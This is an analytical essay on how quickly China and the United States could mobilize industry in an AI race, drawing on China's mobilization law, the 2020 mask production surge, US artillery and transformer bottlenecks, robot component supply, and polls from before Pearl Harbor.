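China's government could legally begin a mobilization within days. Its National Defense Mobilization Law, passed in 2010 and heavily revised in August 2026, allows the state to requisition private property, switch factories to military goods and assign civilians to support work. China has never declared mobilization under this law, so evidence of how it might work comes from the 2020 pandemic, military exercises and complaints by Chinese officials and researchers.

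### Who can order mobilization

The revised law, printed in full by the Communist Party website 党建网 in *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), has the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual meetings, decide on general or partial mobilization. The president then issues the order. The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, make the request for mobilization. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, those two bodies can start mobilizing before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. Xi Jinping leads the party and chairs the military commission, so the formal steps would probably cause little delay.

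This emergency shortcut was already in Lexis China's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010). The revision adds threats to China's "development interests" as grounds for mobilizing. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the revised wording could let Beijing use the law short of war, according to Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*. A 2020 revision of the broader National Defense Law had already included the phrase "development interests." An American lead in superintelligence could plausibly count as a threat to those interests, which would give a Chinese government in the position *AI 2027* describes legal grounds to mobilize before any fighting.

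An American president can act at least as easily. A 1976 law lets the president declare a national emergency without a vote in Congress, and priority ratings under the Defense Production Act need no declaration. But American emergency powers are spread across more than a hundred provisions. According to *Senate Report 93-549*, nobody knew how much power Congress had delegated when a Senate committee set out to list these provisions in the 1970s. The Chinese law combines requisition, war production, civilian service and control of whole industries in one statute, and Chinese courts are not independent enough to block its use.

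### What the state can demand

The April 2026 draft of the revision, in NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), describes requisition as follows:

1. A military or militia unit states what it needs.
2. A county or higher government takes the property, registers it and gives the owner a receipt.
3. The government arranges any military modifications.
4. After use, the government restores the property and returns it, or pays compensation if it can't.

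The state can requisition civilian property, including factories, machines, trucks and datacenters, when its stockpiles cannot meet the need in time. Homes and household necessities are exempt, as are the essentials of nurseries, care homes and similar institutions.

Owners receive "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses. That might cover a damaged press but not the export customers a car company lost while it made robots. Owners would therefore have reason to understate their spare capacity before a mobilization, as American carmakers may have done in 1941.

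The final law also provides for expropriation, which transfers ownership, whereas requisition normally takes property only for a time. A Taiwanese analyst quoted in Domino Theory called this a "blank check" that could reach foreign companies in China. The change is probably smaller than it looks, because the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), as published by China Daily, already mentions compensation for both expropriation and requisition.

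Companies with assigned war production tasks must keep the necessary equipment, materials, data and software in peacetime, train specialist teams, and write and regularly rehearse plans for switching production. After mobilization, their suppliers must serve them first. An American company, by contrast, can refuse a rated order for something it doesn't make. China's preparations would help most with familiar weapons, because a factory that has rehearsed making artillery shells would still lack the tooling for a robot that AI had only recently designed.

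Under the draft, authorities can call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to support the army, repair war damage or help keep order. Those exempt include pregnant women, people too ill to serve and staff of compulsory schools. The upper age limit does not apply to people with special technical skills, and employees keep their wages while they serve. Authorities can fine companies that refuse their duties and compel companies and individuals to comply. They can also take control of banking, transport, energy, communications and trade. The final law requires such special measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely, according to Datenna (2026), a company that analyzes Chinese data.

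Two other laws cover transport and reservists. The National Defense Transportation Law, in force since 2017, requires large transport companies to organize ships, vehicles and crews that can support the military, and lets the government requisition civilian transport. The Reservists Law took effect in March 2023 and separated the militia, a part-time civilian force, from the military reserve. The revised mobilization law therefore uses a broader category that includes reservists, militia members and registered technical specialists.

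### Who commands whom

No single agency runs the system. The table shows the main bodies and the authorities above them.

| Body | What it does | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|
| State Council and Central Military Commission | Organize mobilization nationwide | Party leadership |
| National Defense Mobilization Commission | Coordinates ministries and the military, and draws up the national plan | Party Central Committee |
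| Military's National Defense Mobilization Department | Oversees provincial military districts, reserves and militia | Central Military Commission |
| Local mobilization commissions | Coordinate within a province, city or county | Party committee at the same level, with guidance from the commission above |
| Local mobilization offices | Do the commissions' daily work | Local government |
| People's armed forces departments in companies | Recruit soldiers and organize militia | Company party committee and local military authorities |

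*China's National Defense Mobilization Law* (Lee and Kim, 2023) dates the national commission to 1994. The commission can agree on a measure, but its member agencies have to carry it out. Each provincial commission is led by the province's own party committee, while the commission above it has the power to guide it. A factory could therefore receive a production task from a ministry, a request for militia from the local military district and instructions about land and electricity from the city. If the ministries and the military disagreed, the dispute might have to go to Xi or his appointee, as American disputes went to Roosevelt until 1943.

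Much of this structure is new. A military reorganization in 2015 and 2016 created the mobilization department and put provincial military districts under it, according to CCAS's *China-PLA*. The reorganization left gaps between military and civilian duties. China's leaders decided on a further reform in 2019, and the legislature suspended parts of the 2010 law for it in October 2021, according to the official explanation in NPC Observer (2026). Lianhe Zaobao's *中国《国防动员法》大修 理顺军地权责强化平战转换* (2026) reports that local governments began opening mobilization offices in late 2022, many of them in existing civil air defense offices. The legislature brought the law into line with the reform in August 2026, seven years after leaders decided on it. The government was in no hurry during those years, but the new offices have had little time to practice.

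Since 2019 state-owned companies have also set up people's armed forces departments, and the practice has spread to some private companies and universities, according to The Diplomat (2024). A defense ministry spokesman said the departments were both the party's military office in a company and a recruiting arm of the government, according to VOA. He said the militias could help in anything from a large mobilization to a natural disaster, but did not say how many companies had them. The departments' existence is weak evidence about production, because a department that can supply 100 trained volunteers may not know how to retool an assembly line. Calling up workers also takes them away from the factory.

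### Outdated lists and weak incentives

Planners need to know what factories contain before they can convert them. China surveys its "mobilization potential", the people, equipment, materials and production capacity it could use in a war. Recorded Future's *Inside China's National Defense Mobilization Reform* (2022), based largely on a draft military document publicly available online, found that Chinese planners also count resources abroad.

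The revised law requires survey results to be updated continuously and makes the surveys part of the government's regular statistics. It also explicitly requires, for the first time, that the companies and people surveyed supply accurate information. These changes suggest that earlier surveys were often late or incomplete. The law also clarifies who must write mobilization plans, according to Li Weihai, a law professor interviewed in the Chinese military press by 佟 (2026), in *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*.

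Local officials had little reason to care about mobilization because it did not add to economic growth, the main basis for their promotion, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *National Defense Mobilization*. Military districts ended up doing work that civilian governments should have done, and the Central Military Commission's agencies often drafted rules that were the State Council's responsibility. The new law sets performance targets for officials and tests of mobilization capability, but it is too early to know whether these will count as much as growth.

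Drones are the closest published test of whether China could redirect a modern industry. China has about 70 percent of the world's drone production capacity, but researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that its industry could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime needs. An article from Dong Fang Hong, a defense think tank in Beijing, attributed the shortfall mostly to the difficulty of mobilizing civilian companies, according to Domino Theory. The article argued that resources the state cannot quickly find, organize and allocate are "just potential resources and not actual defense capabilities". The 60 percent estimate depends on how large a war the researchers assumed, but they had little reason to exaggerate China's weakness in an industry it dominates.

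AI could help most with this sort of problem. A capable system could compare tax records, customs data, electricity use and machine purchases to find factories that the surveys missed. Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* reports that the military newspaper PLA Daily has described using large AI models to turn civilian resources into military capability automatically. The revised law gives the state a basis for collecting the data. Li also lists computing power among the resources that mobilization now covers, so the law would support concentrating AI chips, as China does in *AI 2027*.

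### Masks and hospitals in 2020

In early 2020, China expanded mask production faster than robot production grows in *AI 2027*. The February figures below come from China's planning ministry, and the April figure comes from a government white paper.

| Date in 2020 | Masks made per day | Daily capacity |
|---|---|---|
| February 1 | About 10 million | About 21 million |
| February 29 | 116 million | 110 million |
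| End of April | More than 200 million | – |

Output doubled about every eight days in February. It started unusually low because factories had closed for the Lunar New Year and travel restrictions kept workers at home. Bringing existing plants back to full use roughly doubled output. New capacity raised it another fivefold, which is still a very large increase for four weeks. Growth then slowed, and the next doubling took more than two months.

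China increased mask production in early 2020 with public health powers and money, without declaring a defense mobilization. Officials helped factories reopen, decided where medical supplies went and promised to buy any surplus. High prices attracted thousands of companies. The carmaker BYD built its own mask machines and was making 5 million masks a day by mid-March, about six weeks after it started.

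Mask production is relatively easy to expand because the machines are small and cheap and workers need little training. Even so, the industry soon ran short of meltblown fabric, the filter layer, and its price rose more than tenfold. The state oil company Sinopec built two production lines for the fabric in Beijing in 12 days, but it did so inside an existing petrochemical complex. Quality also suffered, and by late April regulators had seized more than 89 million substandard masks. A robot contains hundreds of parts that could each run short in the same way, and production of most of them would take longer to expand.

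In early February the city of Dali, in Yunnan province, requisitioned a shipment of masks bound for Chongqing, citing its emergency powers. Higher officials ordered the city to return the masks and punished those responsible. In a wider mobilization, many local governments would have the same motive to take scarce parts before another region could use them.

Wuhan's emergency hospitals are the best-known example of Chinese construction speed. The city decided on January 23 to build Huoshenshan Hospital, which received its first patients on February 4. Leishenshan Hospital took about two weeks. Together, the two hospitals had roughly 2,600 beds. Thousands of workers assembled prefabricated rooms around the clock, using a design based on a Beijing hospital from the 2003 SARS epidemic.

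The city got far more beds by converting stadiums and exhibition halls into 16 temporary hospitals, which provided about 13,000 beds for patients with mild illness. The first opened within days of the decision. Both methods depended on equipment and building modules that suppliers already had or could make quickly. They also drew medical staff and materials from the rest of China, which would be harder if every province were mobilizing at once.

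### Civilian ferries

The Chinese army regularly uses large civilian ferries to move troops and vehicles in exercises. In some exercises, ferries with strengthened ramps have launched amphibious vehicles directly into the sea. Since 2015 China has also had technical standards for making several types of new merchant ship suitable for military use.

After studying the 2021 and 2022 exercises, former US naval intelligence officer J. Michael Dahm concluded in *More Chinese Ferry Tales* (2023) that the civilian fleet probably still could not provide the landing capability or supplies needed to invade Taiwan without good ports. China has since tested barges that form a temporary pier, and its fleet of vehicle-carrying ships has grown, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026).

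The ferry exercises are good evidence that the army can work with civilian companies. They are weaker evidence of how fast it could mobilize them, because the army chose the dates and did not have to collect the whole fleet at short notice. Putting an existing ship under military control is also much easier than building something new, and is more like moving computing work between datacenters than converting a car factory.

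### How specialists read the system

Some specialists think the revised law gives China an advantage. Hoffman argues that it makes the system stronger and more coherent, since technology companies must prepare in peacetime for mobilization. In *China’s New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, Kwiatkowski contrasts China with Russia, which spent the year after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine improvising controls over information and industry. Shen Ming-shih, a researcher at a Taiwanese defense institute, told Lianhe Zaobao that the new local offices connect planners with the people who carry out the plans, which should make the chain of command clearer.

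Other evidence suggests that the mobilization system is weaker in practice than on paper. *China's Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System* (Richter and Wang, 2025) describes a system that turned toward economic development and emergencies from the mid-2000s and now has to prepare for war again. According to Recorded Future's *China's Militia Forces Train to "Get Strong" in the New Era*, members' reluctance to train has long reduced the quality of the militia, and provinces have been trying to correct this since late 2023. Corruption is another weakness. In 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defense minister, and accused him of corrupting the military equipment sector.

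The favorable reading is more convincing for resources that already exist, such as ships, trucks, warehouses and computing power. China could probably take control of these within days or weeks, with fewer legal obstacles than the United States would face. The case for a large advantage in new production is weaker. The law can force a supplier to serve a robot factory first but, like an American priority rating, it does not raise the supplier's output. The mask program did raise output, mainly by combining guaranteed purchases with strong pressure from top officials.

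That pressure might also solve the incentive problem in a crisis. Local officials who neglected mobilization plans in peacetime worked very hard on masks and hospitals once their careers depended on it. But the same pressure might also lead them to exaggerate their production figures, which would mislead both human and AI planners.

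## Workers, machine tools and components: what limits a rapid expansion today

Emergency law can move an order to the front of a supplier's line, but it cannot enlarge the supplier's factory. In the United States, large transformers and gas turbines now take more than two years to arrive, and some take four or more. The Army's monthly output of artillery shells is little more than a third of what it had planned to reach by October 2025. Robot makers face fewer shortages, mainly of precision gears and screws, but the specialized machines needed to make those parts are also slow to arrive.

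### Waiting for equipment

The transformer averages below come from a survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie in the second quarter of 2025, reported in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. The other figures are rough, because few manufacturers publish averages.

| Equipment | Time from order to delivery | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks | Custom design, few factories, long queue |
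| Transformer connecting a power plant to the grid | 144 weeks | The same, with even faster growth in demand |
| Large gas turbine | About four years or more | Full order books, few suppliers of blades and large castings |
| Machine tool | Weeks or months for a standard model, about a year for some precision grinders | Small manufacturers, parts that need slow and exact finishing |
| Most advanced chip-printing machine | 12 to 18 months | One manufacturer and one supplier of its mirrors |
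| Rare-earth magnets | Weeks to months | Chinese export licenses |

Manufacturers can't mass-produce large transformers, because they design each one for a particular site and test it individually, according to the trade fair CWIEME Berlin. Workers wind many of the coils by hand, then dry the assembled unit in an oven for days. The United States imports about 80 percent of its large transformers and has only one producer of the special steel for their cores, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

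Most of the wait for a new transformer is probably time spent in a queue behind other orders. Transformers took about 50 weeks to arrive in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. If factories still need about 50 weeks to design and build one, the queue accounts for the other 78 weeks of the present 128-week average. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that he could deliver a standard unit 12 to 14 months after a customer approved the drawings. He blamed longer waits on utilities buying only from familiar suppliers. Tarver has an interest in saying so, but his figure is close to the 2021 average.

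AI could find suppliers like Tarver's for the first few robot factories, but not for every buyer, because Wood Mackenzie estimated that supply fell 30 percent short of American demand in 2025. Siemens Energy expects to open a plant in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy one in Virginia by 2028. Even so, Johns Hopkins researchers warn that shortages of grid equipment could become acute by 2030 (Trapnell, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, 2026). The wait for the largest units already reaches four years (pv magazine, 2026).

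Gas turbines have a similar queue. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, the largest American manufacturer, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines and planned to make 20 gigawatts a year. Chevron ordered seven large turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). Turbine makers expand cautiously because a boom in the early 2000s left them with idle factories. They also depend on a few foundries that can cast blades to withstand extreme heat. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, and xAI used them to power its Memphis datacenter in months.

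The Dutch company ASML sold only about 50 of its most advanced chip-printing machines in 2025, and it is barred from selling them to China. Each machine contains mirrors that the German supplier Zeiss takes many months to polish and measure.

China makes about 90 percent of the world's rare-earth magnets. In April 2025 it began to require export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. An official review can take 45 working days. Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it lacked magnets. In a race over AI, Beijing could refuse the licenses. An American robot maker would then have to wait for new magnet plants, use weaker magnets or redesign its motors.

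### Electricians, welders and machinists

American electricians usually train for four or five years and machinists for about four. Welders can learn basic work in a few months, but the hardest jobs, such as joining pipes inside a submarine, take years of practice. These times overstate the delay in an emergency, because apprentices do useful work while they learn. In Danville, Virginia, a program for the defense industry teaches beginners one trade, such as welding or machining, in 16 weeks.

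Short courses are not enough for shipyards, which also struggle to keep the workers they train. The US Navy has been ordering two attack submarines a year, but the two yards that build them have recently completed only about 1.2 a year. Navy officials estimate that submarine builders and their suppliers need to hire about 140,000 people over a decade. In some trades, about half of new shipyard workers leave within a year, often because easier jobs pay nearly as well. Experienced workers therefore spend much of their time teaching people who then quit. Higher pay, like the wages and shares that attract workers to the zones in *AI 2027*, would keep more of the new workers.

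AI instruction would help some trades more than others. Electricians spend much of their training learning rules and how to diagnose faults, and AI could supply that knowledge through a headset. Welding and fine machining depend more on practiced hand movements. Boeing reported that technicians who followed wiring instructions in smart glasses worked about 25 percent faster. That is a useful gain from simple guidance, and better AI could increase it, but the technicians already knew how to do the work.

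Epoch AI estimates that producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building these plants would require about 40,000 workers, and running them another 40,000 to 120,000. The United States has more than 8 million construction workers, so the total is manageable. Toolmakers, electricians and specialists who calibrate machines would be scarcer, because every other expanding industry would need them too.

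### The artillery shell expansion since 2022

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American plants made about 14,000 standard 155 mm artillery shells a month. The Army soon had money, urgent orders and permission to skip ordinary contracting rules. More than four years later, it had raised output to only 36,000 a month.

Most of the early growth in 155mm shell production came from existing plants. Extra shifts and spending on suppliers helped double production to about 30,000 a month, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army and industry partners mobilize to boost US artillery production*. The Army first aimed for 85,000 a month by 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Boost 155mm Ammo Production To 85,000 Rounds Per Month*, but later raised the goal to 100,000 and moved the deadline up to 2025. The interim targets below are from The Defense Post's *US Army Q4 Plan to Produce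 100,000 Artillery Shells Delayed*.

| Date | Monthly target | Approximate monthly output |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | – | 14,000 |
| October 2024 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| April 2025 | 75,000 | 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 100,000 (due October 2025) | 36,000 |

Officials kept expecting the new shell factories to work soon. In June 2025, the Army's armaments chief thought the final production target would slip by only a few months, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). A month later, the Army was aiming to reach it in spring 2026, and output had not risen for nearly a year (Minadeo, *Army's 155mm production rate stalls*, 2025).

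One factory forges and machines a shell's steel body, and another fills it with explosive. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the bodies were limiting production, according to Army Times (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned per month | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
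| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | 46,000 |

The shell bodies add up to 46,000, but the Army reported only 36,000 finished shells. The two Pennsylvania plants together made exactly 36,000, so the Army's figure may exclude Canada.

Scranton fell behind because of trouble upgrading old equipment. Mesquite was a new, highly automated plant run by General Dynamics, and ProPublica interviewed 36 people to find out why it failed. In late 2022 General Dynamics proposed a faster method from the Turkish firm Repkon, in which a machine squeezes spinning steel into shape. Repkon already had a production line available, but had designed it for an older shell made of different steel. Repkon told the Army it could not show its customers' working lines. The Army ordered three lines without seeing the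 equipment make the newer shell.

The plant opened in May 2024, 18 months after the first contract. The machines cracked the steel, presses deformed the shells, and robot arms dropped hot metal and caught fire. By August 2025 General Dynamics had missed eight deadlines, and the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. It had paid $533 million without receiving a usable shell. General Dynamics disputes ProPublica's account, but the inspector general also found that the plant had produced no acceptable parts. The company is spending $200 million of its own money, partly on traditional machines like Scranton's, and expects to begin production in 2027.

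Congress had helped the Army move quickly by lifting competition requirements and letting companies start before agreeing on final terms. Ordinary contracting might have exposed the problem by making the Army compare other proposals. A permitting waiver removes different rules, but it could have a similar effect if officials also stop checking whether the equipment works. The Army had some reason to take the risk, because ordering new conventional machines would also have been slow. But it could have bought and tested one line before ordering two more.

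The Army's remaining plan reaches 100,000 shell bodies a month only at the end of 2028, with 71,000 from the three older plants, 20,000 from Mesquite and 9,000 from new suppliers that should be ready by then. Capacity to fill shells is growing faster, and the Army expects it to reach 140,000 a month by December 2027, according to Altman's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026), but there would not be enough bodies to use all of it. American stocks have fallen by more than 3.6 million shells since Russia invaded Ukraine. Replacing them at 36,000 a month would take more than eight years, even if no more shells were used in that time.

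New filling plants also take time. *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025) reported the contract for a complex in Iowa in August 2025. Construction did not begin until July 2026, according to *Army breaks ground on state-of-the-art ammunition plant in Iowa* (Chambers, 2026).

Explosives may limit production next. The United States has not made TNT since 1986, partly because the process causes heavy pollution. The Army began replacing TNT with a safer explosive in 2014 but switched back because one ingredient was hard to get, according to Reuters. Russia and China have stopped selling TNT to the United States, and Poland now sends much of its output to Ukraine or keeps it, as Peck reported in *US Army plans research center to boost explosives production* (2026). A TNT plant under construction in Kentucky should be ready in February 2029,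 more than four years after the contract, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army commits $404M to build its first TNT plant*. RDX and HMX, which are more powerful than TNT, come from a single American plant, according to Aris's *US running out of explosives due to Tennessee plant bottleneck* (2026). In Europe too, the capacity to forge shells is growing faster than the supply of explosives, according to Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026).

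### Missiles and the value of earlier orders

Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, compared four guided missiles the United States had sent to Ukraine. Congress and the Pentagon supplied emergency money and fast contracts for all four, but output grew most for missiles the military was already buying before the invasion. Production of the Patriot system's PAC-3 MSE interceptor doubled from 2022 to 2024, while production of the simpler Javelin anti-tank missile rose by only 14 percent.

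Production of the Stinger anti-aircraft missile was the hardest to restart. The Pentagon ordered replacements within 20 days of receiving funding in May 2022, but the United States had not bought one for 18 years. Suppliers no longer made some electronic parts, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. Officials and the manufacturer later expected no deliveries before mid-2026.

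Four cases chosen for comparison cannot prove that earlier orders caused the difference, but obsolete parts clearly explain the Stinger delay. AI could have shortened the delay by identifying those parts years earlier and designing replacements within days. The manufacturer would still have had to make the new parts and test them in a working missile.

Defense suppliers also depend heavily on one another. According to Loidolt, an earlier study of 35 important munitions found that 98 percent of the critical parts from lower-level suppliers had only one source. Production of a new American tank shell also stalled, with the manufacturer delivering just 1.5 percent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026, according to Peck's *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell* (2026).

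Munitions are a pessimistic comparison for robots. Munitions makers have one main customer, strict safety rules and almost no civilian market, so they have little reason to build spare capacity. If AGI made humanoids useful, private demand would be enormous and many companies could compete to supply parts.

### Gears, screws, motors and batteries for robots

A humanoid's rotary actuators usually combine a motor with a reducer, which turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. A linear actuator uses a screw to turn rotation into a push or pull. Sensors measure the position and force of each joint.

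Epoch AI divided the world's current output of each part by the number a fairly simple humanoid needs. The result is a ceiling on humanoid production, because it assumes robot makers could take parts from every other customer.

| Part | Humanoids per year that current output could equip |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers, often for elbows | 500,000 |
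| Strain wave reducers, for compact joints | 1 million |
| Torque sensors and precise position sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Bearings and batteries are far more plentiful. If each humanoid robot carried 2 kilowatt-hours of batteries, 10 million robots would use about 1 percent of the world's annual battery production.

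Motors also need rare-earth magnets. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, estimates that building 10 million humanoid robots would take about 12 percent of the world's supply of heavy rare earths and about 10 percent of the main light ones. That would strain the market but not stop production, provided China kept exporting.

Reducers are hard to make because their gears must fit to within micrometers. Manufacturers cut the gears from strong steel, harden them and grind them on precise machines. Roller screws need similar grinding. A sudden rush of orders for these parts would therefore increase demand for grinding machines, and many of the best come from a few companies in Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Part of the shortage exists only because demand has been low. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* reports that suppliers see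 too few orders to justify dedicated production lines for humanoid parts.

Epoch AI expects reducer output to grow at least fourfold by 2030 under current expansion plans. After a demand shock, it considers 10- to 30-fold growth plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030. The upper half of that range would need aggressive expansion and robots with simple hands. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America forecasts shipments of 1.2 million humanoids in 2030 without a shock.

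Epoch AI also looked at how much production accelerated in earlier emergencies. For example, American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilization and 2.8-fold a year during it. Across the most comparable cases, the annual growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. The same acceleration in today's growth of robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones implies that output would double every 10 to 16 months. The same method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, but it starts from 200,000 a year in 2027, more than 12 times the 2025 output.

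The scenario in *AI 2027* requires production to reach 12 million robots a year within four or five months of the announcement of the special economic zones. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a similar number of humanoids would take about three years after a demand shock. If all the scenario's robots were humanoids, AI would have to make the expansion seven to nine times faster. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out superhuman managers and robots that build more robots, so it is not a limit on what superintelligence could do.

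Single companies can grow much faster. The Chinese manufacturer Agibot shipped 5,000 humanoids in three months, as many as in its previous three years, according to Koetsier's *Agibot Shipped A Staggering 5,000 Humanoid Robots In The Last 3 Months*. But a few thousand robots do not require new gear factories.

Drones would be the quickest robots to mobilize. Ukraine raised production of small attack drones to more than 2 million a year, starting in workshops rather than purpose-built factories. Epoch AI thinks the world could make 100 to 200 million drones of all kinds a year by the end of 2030. A government worried mainly about war could therefore get many new weapons before it had many humanoid workers.

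### Which delays could AI shorten?

Proponents of rapid mobilization can point out that human managers caused many of these delays. Both *AI 2027* and Forethought rely on AI to direct the work instead. The table separates the delays AI could address directly from those that depend mainly on materials and machines.

| Delay | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Order parts early and spot conflicts between projects | Making parts when suppliers are full |
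| Training | Guide each worker through a task | Practicing hand skills |
| Scarce parts | Redesign products to avoid them | Testing the new design |
| Spare capacity | Find idle machines and unsold equipment | Persuading owners and moving the machines |
| Curing and casting | Choose faster materials or smaller parts | Hardening, cooling and drying |
| Shipping | Use nearby suppliers and send light parts by air | Moving heavy machinery, often for weeks by sea |
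| Machines that make machines | Use the existing ones around the clock | Building more of them |

Ordinary concrete reaches its design strength in about 28 days, although builders can often continue sooner, and a well-run project could do other work while it hardens. Solid rocket fuel has to cure inside the motor for several days, according to Contrary Research, an investor's research group. Advanced chips take about three months to pass through a factory. These steps are short compared with the years in the earlier examples, which supports the proponents' case.

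Production equipment causes the longest physical delay. Suppose a company has 100 gear grinders and needs 1,000. Better scheduling might double the output of the existing machines, but the company would still need hundreds more. The grinder manufacturer would need castings, bearings and electronics, and might have to enlarge its own factory first. AI could look for alternatives, such as molding some gears or designing joints that need less precision. These might work very well, but someone would have to run the joints for thousands of hours to learn how they wear. Simulation and accelerated tests could shorten that trial, perhaps greatly.

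Mesquite gives both sides some support. A capable AI could have warned the Army that equipment for a different steel was a bad choice and planned a small trial. But the supplier kept its working lines and some machine passwords secret, and intelligence alone would not have given the AI that information. General Dynamics is now bringing in an AI company, Deterrence, to help run the plant. If production starts soon afterwards, the effect of the AI will be hard to separate from that of the conventional machines.

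Skeptics of a rapid expansion have a stronger case about the first months than about the following years. At the start, an AI would have to work with existing machines. But if it directed suppliers as well as factories, it could identify early which component was slowest to produce, expand production of that component first and avoid repeating mistakes at every plant. Those gains would accumulate with each round of construction.

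### A critical path for one robot plant

A project's critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. The example below is for a large new American robot plant, assuming all permits are waived and enough parts are available. The durations are illustrative.

| Step | Can start after | Optimistic months | Pessimistic months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design the building and prepare the site | Decision | 1 | 4 |
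| 2. Construct the building | Step 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 3. Obtain a transformer and grid connection | Decision | 3 | 30 |
| 4. Design the production line | Decision | 1 | 4 |
| 5. Receive the machines | Step 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 6. Install and calibrate them | Steps 2 and 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 7. Raise output to the target rate | Steps 3 and 6 | 3 | 12 |

In the optimistic case, the building is ready in month 5 and the machines arrive in month 6. Installation ends in month 8, when production can begin, and the plant reaches its target rate in month 11. In the pessimistic case, installation ends in month 24, but power isn't available until month 30, and the plant reaches its target rate in month 42.

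Suppose AI improves the pessimistic case by making both designs almost instantly, finding a transformer before installation ends and halving the time needed to raise output. The machines then arrive in month 14, installation ends in month 20 and the plant reaches its target in month 26. AI has saved 16 months, and waiting for machines takes up more than half of the remaining 26.

Moving into an existing factory with enough electricity would remove the first three steps. That would save six months in the original pessimistic case but nothing in the optimistic one, where the machines already arrive after the building is ready. The optimistic plant would still begin production in month 8, compared with month 3 in *AI 2027*. To match the scenario, the company would need to reuse machines already in the factory or have ordered new ones about five months before the zones were announced. A government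 could help by stockpiling standard grinders and transformers before AGI arrived, as the Defense Plant Corporation did with machine tools in 1941.

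## Whether an AI shock would produce political support for mobilization

Within three weeks of Germany's attack on France in May 1940, most Americans supported a larger arms budget, but almost all still opposed going to war. A shock from AI might likewise produce support for spending but not for sacrifice. In 2026, however, Washington and the AI companies reacted to alarming advances mainly with restrictions and talks. Orders to expand production moved more slowly and usually had other justifications.

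### Polls and votes before Pearl Harbor

In September 1939, 90 percent of Americans opposed declaring war on Germany and sending forces to Europe, according to Gallup. But in May 1940, when the German army was overrunning France, 86 percent of those with an opinion approved of adding $1 billion to the $2 billion Congress had already set aside for the armed forces. About three-quarters said they would pay a special tax for it. Both figures come from polls reprinted in Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls January 1940-January 1941*.

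The table also draws on Teaching American History's *Gallup Polls April*, which covers April to October 1941, and on Gallup's account of opinion after Pearl Harbor.

| Date | Proposal | In favor |
|---|---|---|
| September 1939 | Declare war on Germany and send forces | 8% |
| May 1940 | Add $1 billion to defense spending | 86% |
| May 1940 | Declare war on Germany and send forces | 7% |
| June 1940 | Require 20-year-old men to serve for a year | 50% |
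| January 1941 | Lend or lease war materials to Britain | 68% |
| April 1941 | Enter the war | 19% |
| April 1941 | Enter the war if nothing else would defeat Germany and Italy | 68% |
| December 1941 | Declare war on Japan | 97% |

Answers to the two April 1941 questions depended heavily on wording. Most Americans did not want to enter the war, but most would have accepted it if there were no other way to defeat Germany and Italy. A poll that asks whether people want an AI race may similarly be a poor guide to what they would accept if they believed China was about to win one.

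Public opinion did not hold back weapons production. In December 1940, 58 percent of Americans thought the country was not building warplanes fast enough (Gallup, 1941). *Record on defense bills* (Pittsburgh Press, 1941) reports that bills to strengthen the Army, Navy and air forces met little opposition in Congress, while bills that seemed to bring war closer were much harder to pass. The Lend-Lease law took two months to pass and the first peacetime draft took three. Congress limited the draft to one year of service and barred the Army from sending draftees outside the Western Hemisphere, except to US territories.

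In the summer of 1941, Roosevelt asked Congress to keep draftees in the Army beyond their one-year terms. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, warned that it would otherwise lose almost two-thirds of its enlisted men, according to American Heritage's *The Day When We Almost Lost the Army* (2026). Some draftees threatened to desert when their year was up. On August 12, the House approved an 18-month extension by 203 votes to 202, according to a tally sheet displayed by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The Senate approved it by a wider margin.

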